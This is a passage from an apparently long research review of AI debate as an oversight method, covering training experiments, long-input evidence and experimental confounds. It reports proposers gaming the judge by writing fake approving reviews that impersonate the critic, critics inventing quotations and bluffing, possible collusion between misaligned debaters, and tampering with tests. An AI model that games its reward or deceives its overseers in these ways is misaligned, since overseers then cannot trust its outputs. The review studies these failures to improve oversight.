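$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%$$

The improvement is only about two percentage points, based on four runs with a critic, three without, and one with the true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

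Accuracy after the peak matters more, because people want debate for tasks that have no answer key, and without one a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there. Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy fell after the peak while the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for the rest of training.

To measure judge hacking, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

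$$\text{MCC} = J\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

Here *J* is Youden's *J*, the share of correct solutions the judge accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts; *p* is the share of all solutions that are correct, and *q* is the share the judge accepts. Suppose 75 out of 100 solutions are correct. If the judge accepts 70 of those and 10 of the 25 wrong ones, it accepts 80 in total and the score is about 0.58. If the proposer then learns to persuade the judge to accept 74 correct solutions and 22 wrong ones, the total rises to 96 but the score falls to about 0.24. In the actual experiment, the score fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

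### What the proposer learned without an opponent

The proposer that faced no critic learned to write the judge's verdict into its own solutions. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or an approving critic, and by 60% of the way through, almost all did. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

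In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile while a boss adds nine letters in numerical order. At lunch, the secretary mentions that letter 8 is done, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch, so it counted only the possible sets of letters left over from the first seven and answered 2^7, or 128. But letter 9 might already have been typed before lunch, or it might arrive after some of the afternoon's letters have been typed. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and summing over all the sets gives 704.

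After its mistake, the proposer wrote several imaginary reviews, with remarks such as "Bob: OK, sounds right" (Bob was the critic's name) and "Easy win." The judge repeated the faulty argument approvingly and accepted the answer.

Judge hacking also carried over easily to new problems. The gap between results on training problems and new ones was much smaller when the reward came from the judge than when it came from the true answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. A model might therefore learn to fool the judge on every question from just a few where the judge is easy to fool.

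### How the critic helped

With a critic, the proposer did not develop these habits, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, and these criticisms often persuaded the judge. In one debate, the proposer calculated the minimum of an expression using a value that no real numbers meeting the conditions could produce. The critic explained the mistake in fewer than 100 words, and the judge worked through the algebra and agreed.

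The critic also learned to quibble, for example about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. It often conceded early in training but rarely later. Its default instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode them. A critic instructed to make the strongest case against every solution ended up behaving the same way.

Kenton and colleagues tried other ways to prevent judge hacking. Having the judge choose between two solutions sped up hacking, and making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy. In preliminary tests, debates that allowed draws or used a critic that didn't learn were no better than training without a critic. They conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer.

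This conflicts with the results from Arcadia Alignment, in which an unoptimised critic was enough. The most likely explanation is that the experiments optimised the proposer by different amounts. A proposer has little chance to find a fixed critic's blind spots when the best of ten or twenty solutions is chosen, but plenty during a long training run. Both results are tentative, since one comes from preliminary tests and the other from a few dozen questions.

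### A weaker judge and deliberately misleading players

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems alone. This made judge hacking faster, but letting the proposer rebut the critic could compensate. The judge held up worst without a critic, better with one, and best with both a critic and a rebuttal. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge's performance started lower than the normal judge's did with a critic, but declined about as slowly. The proposer also nearly matched its accuracy under the normal judge. The rebuttal had not helped with the normal judge, whose performance was already stable.

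The debates became much less honest. The critic mainly bluffed. It routinely invented quotations from the proposer's solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and it added bold type and capital letters. The weakened judge was easily swayed. When the proposer could reply, it also used bold type, capitals and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after reading the rebuttal, perhaps because the proposer could point out false quotations. Software could have caught the invented quotations, as it did in the experiments with hidden stories, but not a false claim about what a step proves.

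In another test, the proposer was told to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and reach a wrong answer. At first it complied, sometimes clumsily. One solution included "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". The proposer then learned to ignore the instructions because it was easier to convince the judge of a correct answer, and its accuracy peaked at about the usual level. This happened both with and without a critic, but accuracy again peaked higher with debate, which also protected the judge better.

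When the weakened judge also faced a critic instructed to mislead, the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training. The judge's verdicts became less accurate, but the proposer's accuracy improved about as much as with an ordinary critic.

Kenton and colleagues call these tests mild because an instruction to mislead is easier to unlearn than a goal the model acquired in training. They also point out in their summary that two already misaligned AIs could collude to fool the judge. They therefore want to start debate training before that is likely, rather than rely on debate to contain a model that people already distrust.

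### Limiting the critic's words

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic began giving much longer speeches and soon won almost every debate. The judge was treating length as a sign of quality, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. Even with a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, though the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

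The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before choosing its attack, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible attack. A word limit reduces this advantage, but it also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle mistake properly. A limit of 150 words may be enough to identify a bad step in a competition problem, but probably not to explain why a long research argument fails. The successful result therefore depends on a limit that may hinder the critic more as tasks get harder.

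In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept the proposer fixed and trained the critic using the true answers. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones when that was its only task, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on leading the judge to the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change for the critic to learn much from them.

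### Why answers can improve while critiques get worse

The proposer can learn from a judge that is often wrong, as long as correct solutions still earn more reward on average than wrong ones. Suppose the judge initially accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones. The critic then learns to attack every solution, and the judge's acceptance rate falls to 50% for correct solutions and 10% for wrong ones. If 75% of the solutions are correct, the judge's accuracy drops from 82.5% to 60%. But the judge still accepts correct solutions at a rate 40 percentage points higher than wrong ones.

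Training methods often compare several attempts at the same problem and score each by how far its reward is above or below the average. If half the attempts are correct in this example, the average reward is 0.30. A correct attempt is 0.20 above it and a wrong one 0.20 below, so training still favors correct solutions. But training also favors unfair attacks by the critic, because its reward rises whenever the judge rejects a correct solution. This would explain why the Qwen debaters' solutions improved while the judge rejected more of the correct ones.

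By the same arithmetic, training can fail if the critic becomes too persuasive. If the judge accepts only 2% of correct solutions and 1% of wrong ones, the difference is too small to distinguish from random variation in the verdicts, so the proposer has almost nothing to learn from. This may be what happened when the critic had no word limit.

### Whether the critic's lies matter

Kenton and colleagues say in their summary that once the model is deployed, they would use the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. On this view, the critic is like a lawyer who argues one side regardless of the truth, and its lies are acceptable if they make the proposer's answers more accurate. They are still uneasy about the behaviour they saw, partly because the limits needed to control it might also suppress useful criticism.

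Their defence works best in mathematics, where the proposer can usually make a correct solution hard to attack. On a question of policy or research strategy, the true answer may have awkward exceptions, while a false one sounds simple and complete. If unfair criticism damages the true answer more, the proposer will learn to give the false one, and discarding the critic after training won't undo what it learned.

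The critic's dishonesty may also affect the proposer directly, because the same model plays both roles. Kenton and colleagues worry that a coding agent rewarded for tampering with its tests could become more willing to cheat in general. The same could happen to a model rewarded for inventing quotations as a critic. Using separate models would reduce this risk but double the memory needed. None of these experiments tested whether debate training made a model less honest in other situations.

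## Evidence on input and transcript length

The trained debaters argued about the same kind of material as the untrained ones, mostly short stories and competition problems. People who supervise AI already face far longer inputs. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, investigated a hack by AI agents. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to help read them. The investigators then had to question whether those models' reports were truthful.

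Debate might help with that problem, but no published debate experiment appears to have lengthened the source text while keeping everything else the same. Most of the evidence about length comes from tests of how well a single model reads long documents and from a few experiments with longer exchanges.

### How much of a long text the judge sees

Khan and colleagues used stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens, or roughly 5,250 words, and capped the transcript at 900 words. If the transcript had consisted entirely of quotations, with none repeated, the judge would have seen about 17% of a typical story. With the same cap and a text a hundred times longer, the judge would see at most 0.17%. Keeping the share at 17% would require a 90,000-word transcript, which would take six hours to read at 250 words a minute.

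Showing the judge a smaller share of the text doesn't matter if a single clause settles the dispute. Other questions, such as how many of a company's 500 contracts let the supplier raise prices, depend on evidence from throughout the text. The theoretical protocols can handle a count like this because the debaters keep splitting the disputed total, so the amount the judge must read grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. In the experiments with stories, the debaters argued freely and didn't have to narrow the dispute.

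Some questions already need more evidence than a 900-word transcript can hold. Readers in Pang and colleagues' study judged that about a quarter of the hard questions in QuALITY need at least a third of the story, around 1,750 words. Debaters have to summarise most of that text, and software can't verify a summary the way it can verify a quotation.

Khan and colleagues say it is an open question how well their results carry over to subjects that need much more evidence, such as a scientific debate that quotes the published literature. Comparing existing experiments can't answer it. For example, Kenton and colleagues used both stories and Wikipedia articles, but the two sets differ in their questions as well as their length.

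A proper test would add irrelevant text while holding the question and the evidence constant, as *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) does. That study tests models answering questions on their own, but the same method would work for debate. Experimenters could put the evidence from one of Khan and colleagues' stories into increasingly long texts, keeping the same debaters, judge and word limit.

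### Whether longer texts favour the liar

A longer text gives a dishonest debater more lines to quote out of context and makes it harder for the honest debater to find a rebuttal. But it may also contain more passages that contradict the dishonest debater's claim. A toy model with invented numbers illustrates how these effects combine.

Suppose each stretch of text as long as a short story has a probability *t* of containing a line that makes a lie look true. The text has *k* such stretches and *c* passages that would expose the lie, and the honest debater finds each of those passages with probability *p*. The lie succeeds if a misleading line exists and the honest debater finds none of the passages that expose it, so its chance of success is

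$$\bigl(1-(1-t)^k\bigr)\,(1-p)^c$$

The table sets *t* at 10% and assumes that the honest debater searches less thoroughly when there is more to read.

| Text | Passages that expose the lie | Chance of finding each | A misleading line exists | The lie succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short story | 2 | 70% | 10% | 0.9% |
| Ten times longer, more contrary evidence | 20 | 20% | 65% | 0.8% |
| Ten times longer, same contrary evidence | 2 | 20% | 65% | 42% |

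In the second row, the honest debater misses most of the contrary evidence but needs only one piece of it. In the third row, the extra text only helps the liar. If the honest debater could search as well as in the short story, the liar's success rate would fall from 42% to 6%. To bring it back to 0.9%, the honest debater would have to find each passage about 88% of the time.

In this model, the liar never misses a misleading line. If the liar also found each one only 20% of the time, the lie in the third row would succeed about 12% of the time. The liar would still have the easier job, because the liar can use any misleading line, while the honest debater needs a passage that answers the particular lie.

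Which row is more realistic depends on the lie. If a debater claims that two characters hate each other, every friendly scene between them is evidence against it, and a longer novel has more such scenes. If a debater claims that a contract has no penalty for late delivery, a single clause may be the only evidence against it. When experimenters assign the answers, the dishonest debater has to defend whichever false answer it is given, but a debater that chooses its own answer could pick one that the text barely covers.

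Length also affects what the judge can infer when the opponent doesn't object. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that some passage contradicts a claim. If the opponent would find such a passage 90% of the time, its silence lowers that chance to about 9%. If the text is so long that the opponent would find it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 44%.

In Khan and colleagues' debates, honest debaters already had trouble finding good quotations in short stories, and their poor quotations contributed to most of the wrong verdicts. Replies added little in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, so a debater who misses the decisive passage probably can't make up for it by arguing well.

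### How well current models read long texts

Models can now nearly always find a single fact in a long text. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) tested models on facts hidden in texts of up to a million characters, around 30 times the length of Khan and colleagues' stories. Models had to answer a question and cite the lines that supported the answer, much as a debater chooses quotations. When they had to find one fact in the longest texts, GPT-5 scored 94% and Gemini 3 Flash scored 100%. A debater that finds facts this reliably could expose most lies that a single passage contradicts.

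Questions that depend on several facts are harder. When an answer rested on two separate lines, models often cited only some of the evidence. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on texts of 8,000 to a million tokens. Its retrieval test hid eight items in each text. Each model's score was a weighted average over all lengths up to a limit, with longer texts counting more. When the limit rose from 128,000 tokens to a million, GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88 to 47 out of 100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 85 to 50.

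Those two figures exaggerate how quickly models in general decline. On the overall score, which combines eight abilities, the average model lost 24% and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5%. The testers also cut the middle out of any text that was too long for a model's context window, so some scores were lower because the model never received the full text.

Models are also weak at tracking or counting many items across a text. According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), leading models have largely mastered RULER, an older long-text test, but not OOLONG, which requires them to combine information from the whole text. On OOLONG, performance starts to fall at around 40,000 tokens when a model reads everything at once. Beyond that length, a 35-billion-parameter model trained to manage what it kept in its context matched GPT-5.4, although it did worse on shorter texts. Debaters could use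 similar methods to read long sources.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for questions about documents. Across 11 models, accuracy fell by an average of 23.9 percentage points as the input grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, and it fell fastest when models had to combine information from several documents. GLM 4.7 lost only about 3 points by 128,000 tokens but 29 by 200,000, where its fabrication rate reached 47%. Checking quotations in a debate would catch invented ones but would not catch invented summaries.

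The difficulty of the question can matter as much as the length of the text. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and other models on inputs of 128,000 tokens or more. Several models did well on the easier tasks, but every model's performance dropped sharply as the tasks became harder. A debate experiment that lengthened the text but asked only for single facts could therefore make debate look more robust than it is.

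For collections too large to read at once, debaters would need a search tool, which can miss relevant passages. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' examples, the question is which character can't eat brandade, a dish that contains fish, and the only clue is a line saying that Stuart has been vegan for years. The usual tools look for passages that resemble the question, so they can easily miss this line. Banerjee and colleagues also found that search retrieved at least one of the relevant passages far more reliably than it retrieved all of them. This favours a dishonest debater who needs one misleading quotation over an honest debater who has to combine several.

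Models were also worse at citing the right lines when the text contradicted what they had learned in training. This could be a serious problem in a debate, because the honest side may need to cite a surprising passage, such as an unusual clause in an otherwise standard contract. Both debaters are usually copies of one model, so if one overlooks the clause, the other may well overlook it too.

As models get better at reading, honest debaters should benefit most when a single passage exposes the lie. If the rebuttal depends on facts scattered over hundreds of thousands of tokens, there is still a good chance that the honest debater can't assemble it.

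### Long answers

The disputed answer can be long even when there is no hidden text. In the experiments on stories, the answer was usually a phrase or a sentence. Elasky and colleagues used whole programs and grids as answers, but they didn't measure how the benefit of debate changed with answer length.

A critic could become more useful as answers get longer, because it can point the judge to a particular step. The judge may then need to check little else, instead of searching the whole answer for mistakes. This works only if the critic can find the mistake, and models have quickly become better at this. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how often AI models detect errors in research papers that evaluate public policies. In early 2025, the best models found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 they found about five in six, and in July 2026 a model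 called Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%.

The 99% figure comes from papers with one known error each, so it doesn't measure how often Codex 5.6 Sol raises false alarms. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott used an earlier model to check how many reported errors were real. False alarms matter in debate because a critic rewarded for winning has a reason to attack correct work, and a long answer gives it more to attack. If 1% of correct steps would look wrong to the judge when a critic attacked them, a sound argument of 20 steps would have an 18% chance of containing at least one such step, and one of 200 steps would have an 87% chance.

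A critic that finds a real error must also explain it to the judge within any word limit. Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) report in *[Research Note] Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* that debate added little or nothing to a lone judge's performance on whole research codebases.

### Longer debates

Longer debates may not help AI judges, even if longer sources and answers need more explanation. Khan and colleagues tried debates of up to six rounds on 400 questions, and the AI judges did best after one or two. GPT-4-Turbo remained accurate throughout, but weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after two rounds. Khan and colleagues still chose three rounds for their main experiments, so that a debater could make a case, face criticism and respond.

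Consultancy improved with more rounds. The judge had more chances to ask questions, and consultants on both sides became less persuasive as the conversation continued. Debate's lead over consultancy was therefore larger in short exchanges than in long ones.

It isn't clear why longer debates didn't help. Khan and colleagues suggest that the dishonest side becomes more persuasive over time, partly because the honest side fails to choose the best quotations. But as the rounds went on, their own scoring model gave the dishonest debater's drafts a lower chance of winning and the honest debater's drafts a higher one. The model scored each draft against a placeholder reply, though, so the scores didn't reflect what the opponent said in that round.

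Longer speeches lengthen a transcript without adding rounds. Khan and colleagues held a tournament in which debaters aimed for 100, 200 or 300 words per argument, and the AI judge favoured the longer arguments. This shows that a debater gains by writing more than its opponent, but not how accurate the judge would be if both sides wrote more.

A trial with human judges comes closer to answering that. It compared debates with arguments of 80 to 110 words to debates with arguments of 300 to 350 words, whose transcripts came to nearly 2,000 words. Human accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% in all of Khan and colleagues' trials that used fixed transcripts and GPT-4 models as debaters, including this one. Tripling the length of the arguments therefore changed accuracy by no more than about six points. With only 32 questions, the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. In an earlier survey,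 nine of 16 judges said longer arguments were easier to judge, and seven wanted more than three rounds.

All these transcripts are short. A 900-word transcript is about 1,200 tokens, while a 90,000-word one would be about 120,000. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested models that choose from a fixed set of options, as a judge does. One of them, Jev, was right 93.5% of the time on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens but 74.5% of the time at around 20,000. The longer examples weren't longer versions of the same questions, so they may also have been harder.

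In a test that recorded where the key sentence appeared, Jev and two language models used evidence least when it was near the middle of the input. If AI judges read debates the same way, a decisive quotation in the third of six rounds could count for less than a weaker one in the last round.

### When more debate makes a false document convincing

More rounds can also change which source the judge trusts. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to Trust Context*, gave models factual questions with a passage that was either accurate or altered to contain a false answer. One altered passage gave the year of an Iranian village's census as 1966 instead of 2006. One debater defended the answer in the passage and the other defended the model's own answer from memory. The judge saw the passage and the whole debate before answering. The table shows how often the judge was right.

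| Judge | Rounds | True passages | False passages | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 70.0% | 57.3% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 96.0% | 45.7% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 96.0% | 45.3% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 | 61.7% | 50.3% | 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3 | 98.7% | 30.0% | 64.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 5 | 99.3% | 24.7% | 62.0% |

Longer debates made both judges more willing to believe the passage, whether or not it was true. Overall accuracy still rose because half the passages were true. Three rounds are clearly better than one if nearly all documents are reliable, but the extra rounds help a dishonest AI deceive the judge if it can choose or write the document.

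Longer debates reduced accuracy most when the errors were small. With the least altered passages, Claude Sonnet 3.7's accuracy fell from 47% after one round to 3% after five. With the most altered passages, it fell only from 57% to 47%. A small error, such as a date that is off by a few decades, can remain plausible through repeated argument much more easily than an obvious one, such as a census dated in the distant future.

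The honest side in these debates had a difficult task because it could only appeal to the model's memory, which was often wrong, while its opponent could point to a document. Zhou and colleagues calculate that a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that always detected false passages, and then answered from memory, would be right about 48% of the time on those passages. The judge's accuracy on these passages began near that level and ended at about half of it. In the story experiments, the source text was correct by definition and both sides could quote it. The false-passage results are therefore more relevant to debates over documents that might be false, such as an AI agent's report of its own actions.

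### Winning by volume

A longer transcript also has room for more claims, and a large number of claims seems to persuade people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI models and human persuaders held 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, mostly about British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The AI's messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters'. The AI also shifted people's views by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did.

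Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI was still 4.1 points ahead. But when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' usual message length and typing speed, the difference between it and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The researchers changed length and speed together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

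The limits reduced the number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether people felt the persuader had lied (0.05).

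These persuaders had no opponent to correct them. In a debate between two copies of a model, both sides can write equally fast, and a word limit stops either from writing more. The word limits in debate experiments therefore seem sensible for human judges as well as for AI judges with a known bias towards length. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so a debater under a word limit could still gain an advantage by making more, shorter claims.

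If each side has 150 words, a debater who uses 12 words per claim can make 12 claims. If a full rebuttal takes 40 words, the opponent can rebut only three of them, and the judge has to assess the other nine without a rebuttal. Doubling the word limit for both sides would make room for 25 claims but only seven full rebuttals, leaving 18 claims unanswered. Making the debaters settle one disputed claim at a time, as the theoretical protocols do, would remove much of the advantage of making many short claims, but the experiments with longer debates let both sides argue freely.

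## What the experiments hold fixed

Debate experiments have hardly varied several conditions, including source length. Most also match a model against a copy of itself, use questions with one clear answer, and use models that developers have trained to be honest. Each choice makes sense in a single experiment, but if every experiment shares it, none can show what would happen under a different one.

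The table describes the setup of eight main studies. "Assigned" means the experimenters gave one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. "Own answer" means one AI gave its own answer and a critic responded.

| Study | Debaters / judges | Source text | Limit on text | Rounds | Sides | Quotations verified | Debaters trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues (2023) | People, GPT-4 / people | Stories, average 6,300 tokens | 750 characters a turn | Until the judge stops | Assigned | Yes | No |
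| Khan and colleagues (2024) | GPT-4-Turbo and four other models / four models, people | Stories, median 7,000 tokens | 900 words in all | 3 | Assigned | Yes | No, but best-of-N |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Mainly Gemini Pro 1.5 / four models from Gemma 7B upwards | Stories of about 5,000 tokens, other texts, or none | 150 words a turn | 3 | Assigned | Yes, for hidden texts | No, but best of four |
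| Arnesen and colleagues (2024) | Llama 3 8B / GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned | Stories, some over 10,000 tokens | Two speeches a side | 2 | Assigned | Yes | Yes |
| Elasky and colleagues (2026) | Five models, such as Opus 4.6 / five weaker ones, such as Opus 4.5 | None | Fixed budget per speech | 2, after the solution | Own answer, critic may agree | No text to quote | No |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments* (2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 / people, eight models | None | 100 words a turn | 3 | Assigned | No text to quote | No |
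| Small Qwen experiment on mathematics | Qwen3-30B / Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-30B | None | 768 tokens of reasoning | 2 or 4 turns in all | Own answer, critic gains if the judge rejects it | No text to quote | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Gemini 2.5 Flash / Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | None | 50 to 150 words per critique | 2 or 3 turns in all | Own answer, critic gains if the judge rejects it | No text to quote | Yes |

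The source lengths vary less than they appear to. All the stories come from QuALITY, and the two papers that report lengths of 5,000 and 7,000 tokens used the same 400 questions. No two rows differ in only one column, so a difference between two studies' results could have several causes. For this reason, Elasky and colleagues don't try to fully reconcile their results with earlier ones.

### Debaters of equal ability

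Khan and colleagues measured judge accuracy by having each model debate a copy of itself. The two debaters are then equally skilled overall, so the honest debater's advantage comes from arguing for the truth. If that advantage is 100 rating points, then by the Elo formula the judge would be right 64% of the time when the debaters are equally skilled, 50% when the dishonest debater is 100 points more persuasive overall, and 36% when it is 200 points more persuasive. The strongest and weakest debaters they tested with human judges differed by about 200 points.

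Debates between models of unequal ability could easily arise in practice. A developer who worries that two copies of a new model would collude may choose an older model as the critic. The new model would then be the stronger debater every time, including when it lies.

### Consultants that are wrong half the time

Michael and colleagues made their consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time so that judges would start from the same odds in consultancy as in debate. They acknowledge that a model trained on human ratings may be right more often than that. If a consultant is right with probability *p*, then

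$$\text{judge accuracy} = p\,c + (1-p)(1-i)$$

where *c* and *i* are again the judge's chances of believing a consultant who is right and one who is wrong.

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the consultant was right half the time. The AI judge sided with the consultant about 90% of the time and was right 54% of the time, so it must have sided with the consultant in roughly 94% of cases where the consultant was right and 86% of cases where the consultant was wrong. If the consultant were right 90% of the time and nothing else changed, the same judge would be right 86% of the time, compared with 76% with debate. Consultancy would match debate if the consultant were right about 78% of the time.

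Kenton and colleagues (2024) observed such a reversal on the tasks with hidden texts. In open consultancy, where the consultant argues for its own choice, the consultant was right 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate than in open debate.

The even split is still useful because it gives lies enough weight to affect the result. By the same calculation, Khan and colleagues' judge rejected about 14% of wrong answers in consultancy, compared with 76% in debate.

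Judges may also catch a wrong answer more easily when the debater was assigned it than when the debater believes it. Experimenters assign wrong answers on both easy and hard questions, whereas a model makes most of its own mistakes on hard ones. Before self-play training, Arnesen and colleagues asked their debater which answer it would rather defend. It picked the right one on 66% of questions, and the judge was right in 82.5% of debates about those questions. When the debater preferred the wrong answer, the judge was right in only 65.7% of debates. A supervisor trying to catch a model's sincere mistakes should expect accuracy closer to the lower figure.

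Kenton and colleagues found the same pattern in consultancy. Judges were worse at rejecting wrong answers when the consultant had chosen them than when the experimenters had assigned them.

### Questions with two clear answers

All five studies with assigned sides gave the judge two answers, one right and one wrong. This prevents a misleading debater from benefiting from a vague answer. In the story about Mara, a debater that could word its own answer might say she left because of something she learned at the station. That answer could cover both the fever and the quarrel, so an opponent would struggle to refute it, and a judge who accepted it would learn almost nothing.

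*Humans Correct Their Judgments* took precautions against a similar problem. Debaters trained to be truthful might reinterpret their assigned statements until both sides were saying the same thing in different words. Each debater therefore had to keep to a line of argument that fitted a broader position, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed.

An ambiguous question can help the dishonest debater. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates that their strongest judge got wrong on TruthfulQA, a test designed to elicit false answers. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater won by interpreting it in a way that suited its assigned answer. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that careful readers had rated unambiguous, so this tactic was unlikely to affect their results.

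The choice of wrong answer also affects how hard the judge's task is. Kenton and colleagues picked the wrong answer at random for most of their multiple-choice tests, rather than using the most tempting one, and a random wrong answer will often be easier to rule out.

In the mathematics and programming experiments, the AI writes its own answer, but the answer can't be vague because a program has to pass tests and a final number has to match the answer key. Kenton and colleagues (2026) told their judge to decide only whether the final answer was correct, so a proposer with the right number and a faulty proof was supposed to win. A supervisor reviewing a research plan, however, may need to know about exactly this kind of faulty reasoning.

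### Debaters trained to be honest

Kenton and colleagues (2024) warn that training models to be honest may make them worse at arguing for a wrong answer. If so, the measured advantage of debaters assigned the correct answer comes partly from lies being easier to refute and partly from these particular models being poor liars.

Suppose the truth advantage is 100 points, and 60 of those arise because the model lies less fluently than it tells the truth. The judge is then right 64% of the time. If the model did both equally fluently, the advantage would be 40 points and the judge would be right 56% of the time. Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating their study with models trained only to be helpful, which would show how large this effect is.

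Honesty training accounts for only part of the difficulty of defending a wrong answer. Michael and colleagues noticed that their human debaters often took longer to write when defending the wrong answer. To keep the delay from revealing which answer was wrong, they showed the judge both speeches only after both debaters had finished.

### Debaters' own beliefs

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model argues better for what it believes. They used questions with no agreed answer, including moral dilemmas and disputes such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. To find out what four models believed, they asked each model every question five times, and then again with different wording. They kept the 145 of 300 questions that every model answered consistently.

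The four models then debated each other for three rounds before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In both debate and consultancy, all four were more persuasive when they argued for their own view. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Another explanation is that the judge already agreed with them. In debates where both sides spoke at the same time, the judge favoured the same answer to a given question 84.5% of the time on average, even though the debaters and their sides changed. Models with similar training may well share opinions. If Haiku held the same view as most of the debaters, they would win more often when defending it, however well they argued.

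A comparison of individual arguments also casts doubt on the idea that the models were poor liars. Carro and colleagues had GPT-5 compare arguments that the same model had written for and against its own view. GPT-5 tended to prefer the arguments against, rating them clearer and more relevant. If the models had struggled to defend views they didn't hold, we would expect those arguments to look worse. Carro and colleagues suggest they looked better because lying takes more effort, at least for people, and so produces more elaborate arguments. Since the questions have no right answers, the study can't show how any of this affects judge accuracy.

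Carro and colleagues also let models choose which side to defend. When models were given a description of a judge who disagreed with them, they often switched to the judge's side. Without one, they rarely abandoned their own view. Two of the models switched more often when they had no opponent, while the two from OpenAI switched more often in debates. Letting an AI choose its side therefore doesn't ensure that it will argue for what it believes, especially if it can guess what the judge wants to hear.

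### Speaking order

In some of these debates, both sides spoke at the same time. In others, one side spoke second, which let it reply to the other's latest argument and have the last word. Carro and colleagues found that the judge strongly favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing of models. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had found no significant difference in judge accuracy between the two formats.

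Both findings can be true because Kenton and colleagues randomised whether the honest debater spoke first. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time when the honest debater speaks second and 60% when it speaks first. The judge's average is 70%, the same as for a judge who is right 70% of the time in either order. Randomising keeps speaking order from biasing the average, but individual verdicts still depend partly on who spoke last. In training, part of a debater's reward would therefore depend on when it spoke.

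Experimenters can't randomise the speaking order when it is part of the role. If the debate consists of a solution and a critique, the critic always has the last word. When Kenton and colleagues (2026) added a rebuttal, they gave the judge more to read and gave the proposer the last word. The rebuttal helped their weakened judge, but we can't tell from this experiment how much of the benefit came from its content and how much from its position.

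### Simulating a capability gap

Experimenters usually simulate a capability gap by hiding information from the judge or by using a weaker model as the judge. Neither method reproduces the gap between a person and a much more capable AI system.

When the text is hidden from the judge, the judge may even be a stronger model than the debaters. Arnesen and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge debates between copies of Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model whose only advantage was that it could read the story.

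The hidden text can also favour the honest debater. In one of Kenton and colleagues' tasks, the hidden text was an expert's explanation of the right answer, so the dishonest debater had to find evidence in a text written to prove them wrong. A model judge may also know the text already. Michael and colleagues point out that their stories come from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and were probably in GPT-4's training data. Prior knowledge doesn't seem to have helped Khan and colleagues' AI judge, which scored 48% without the story.

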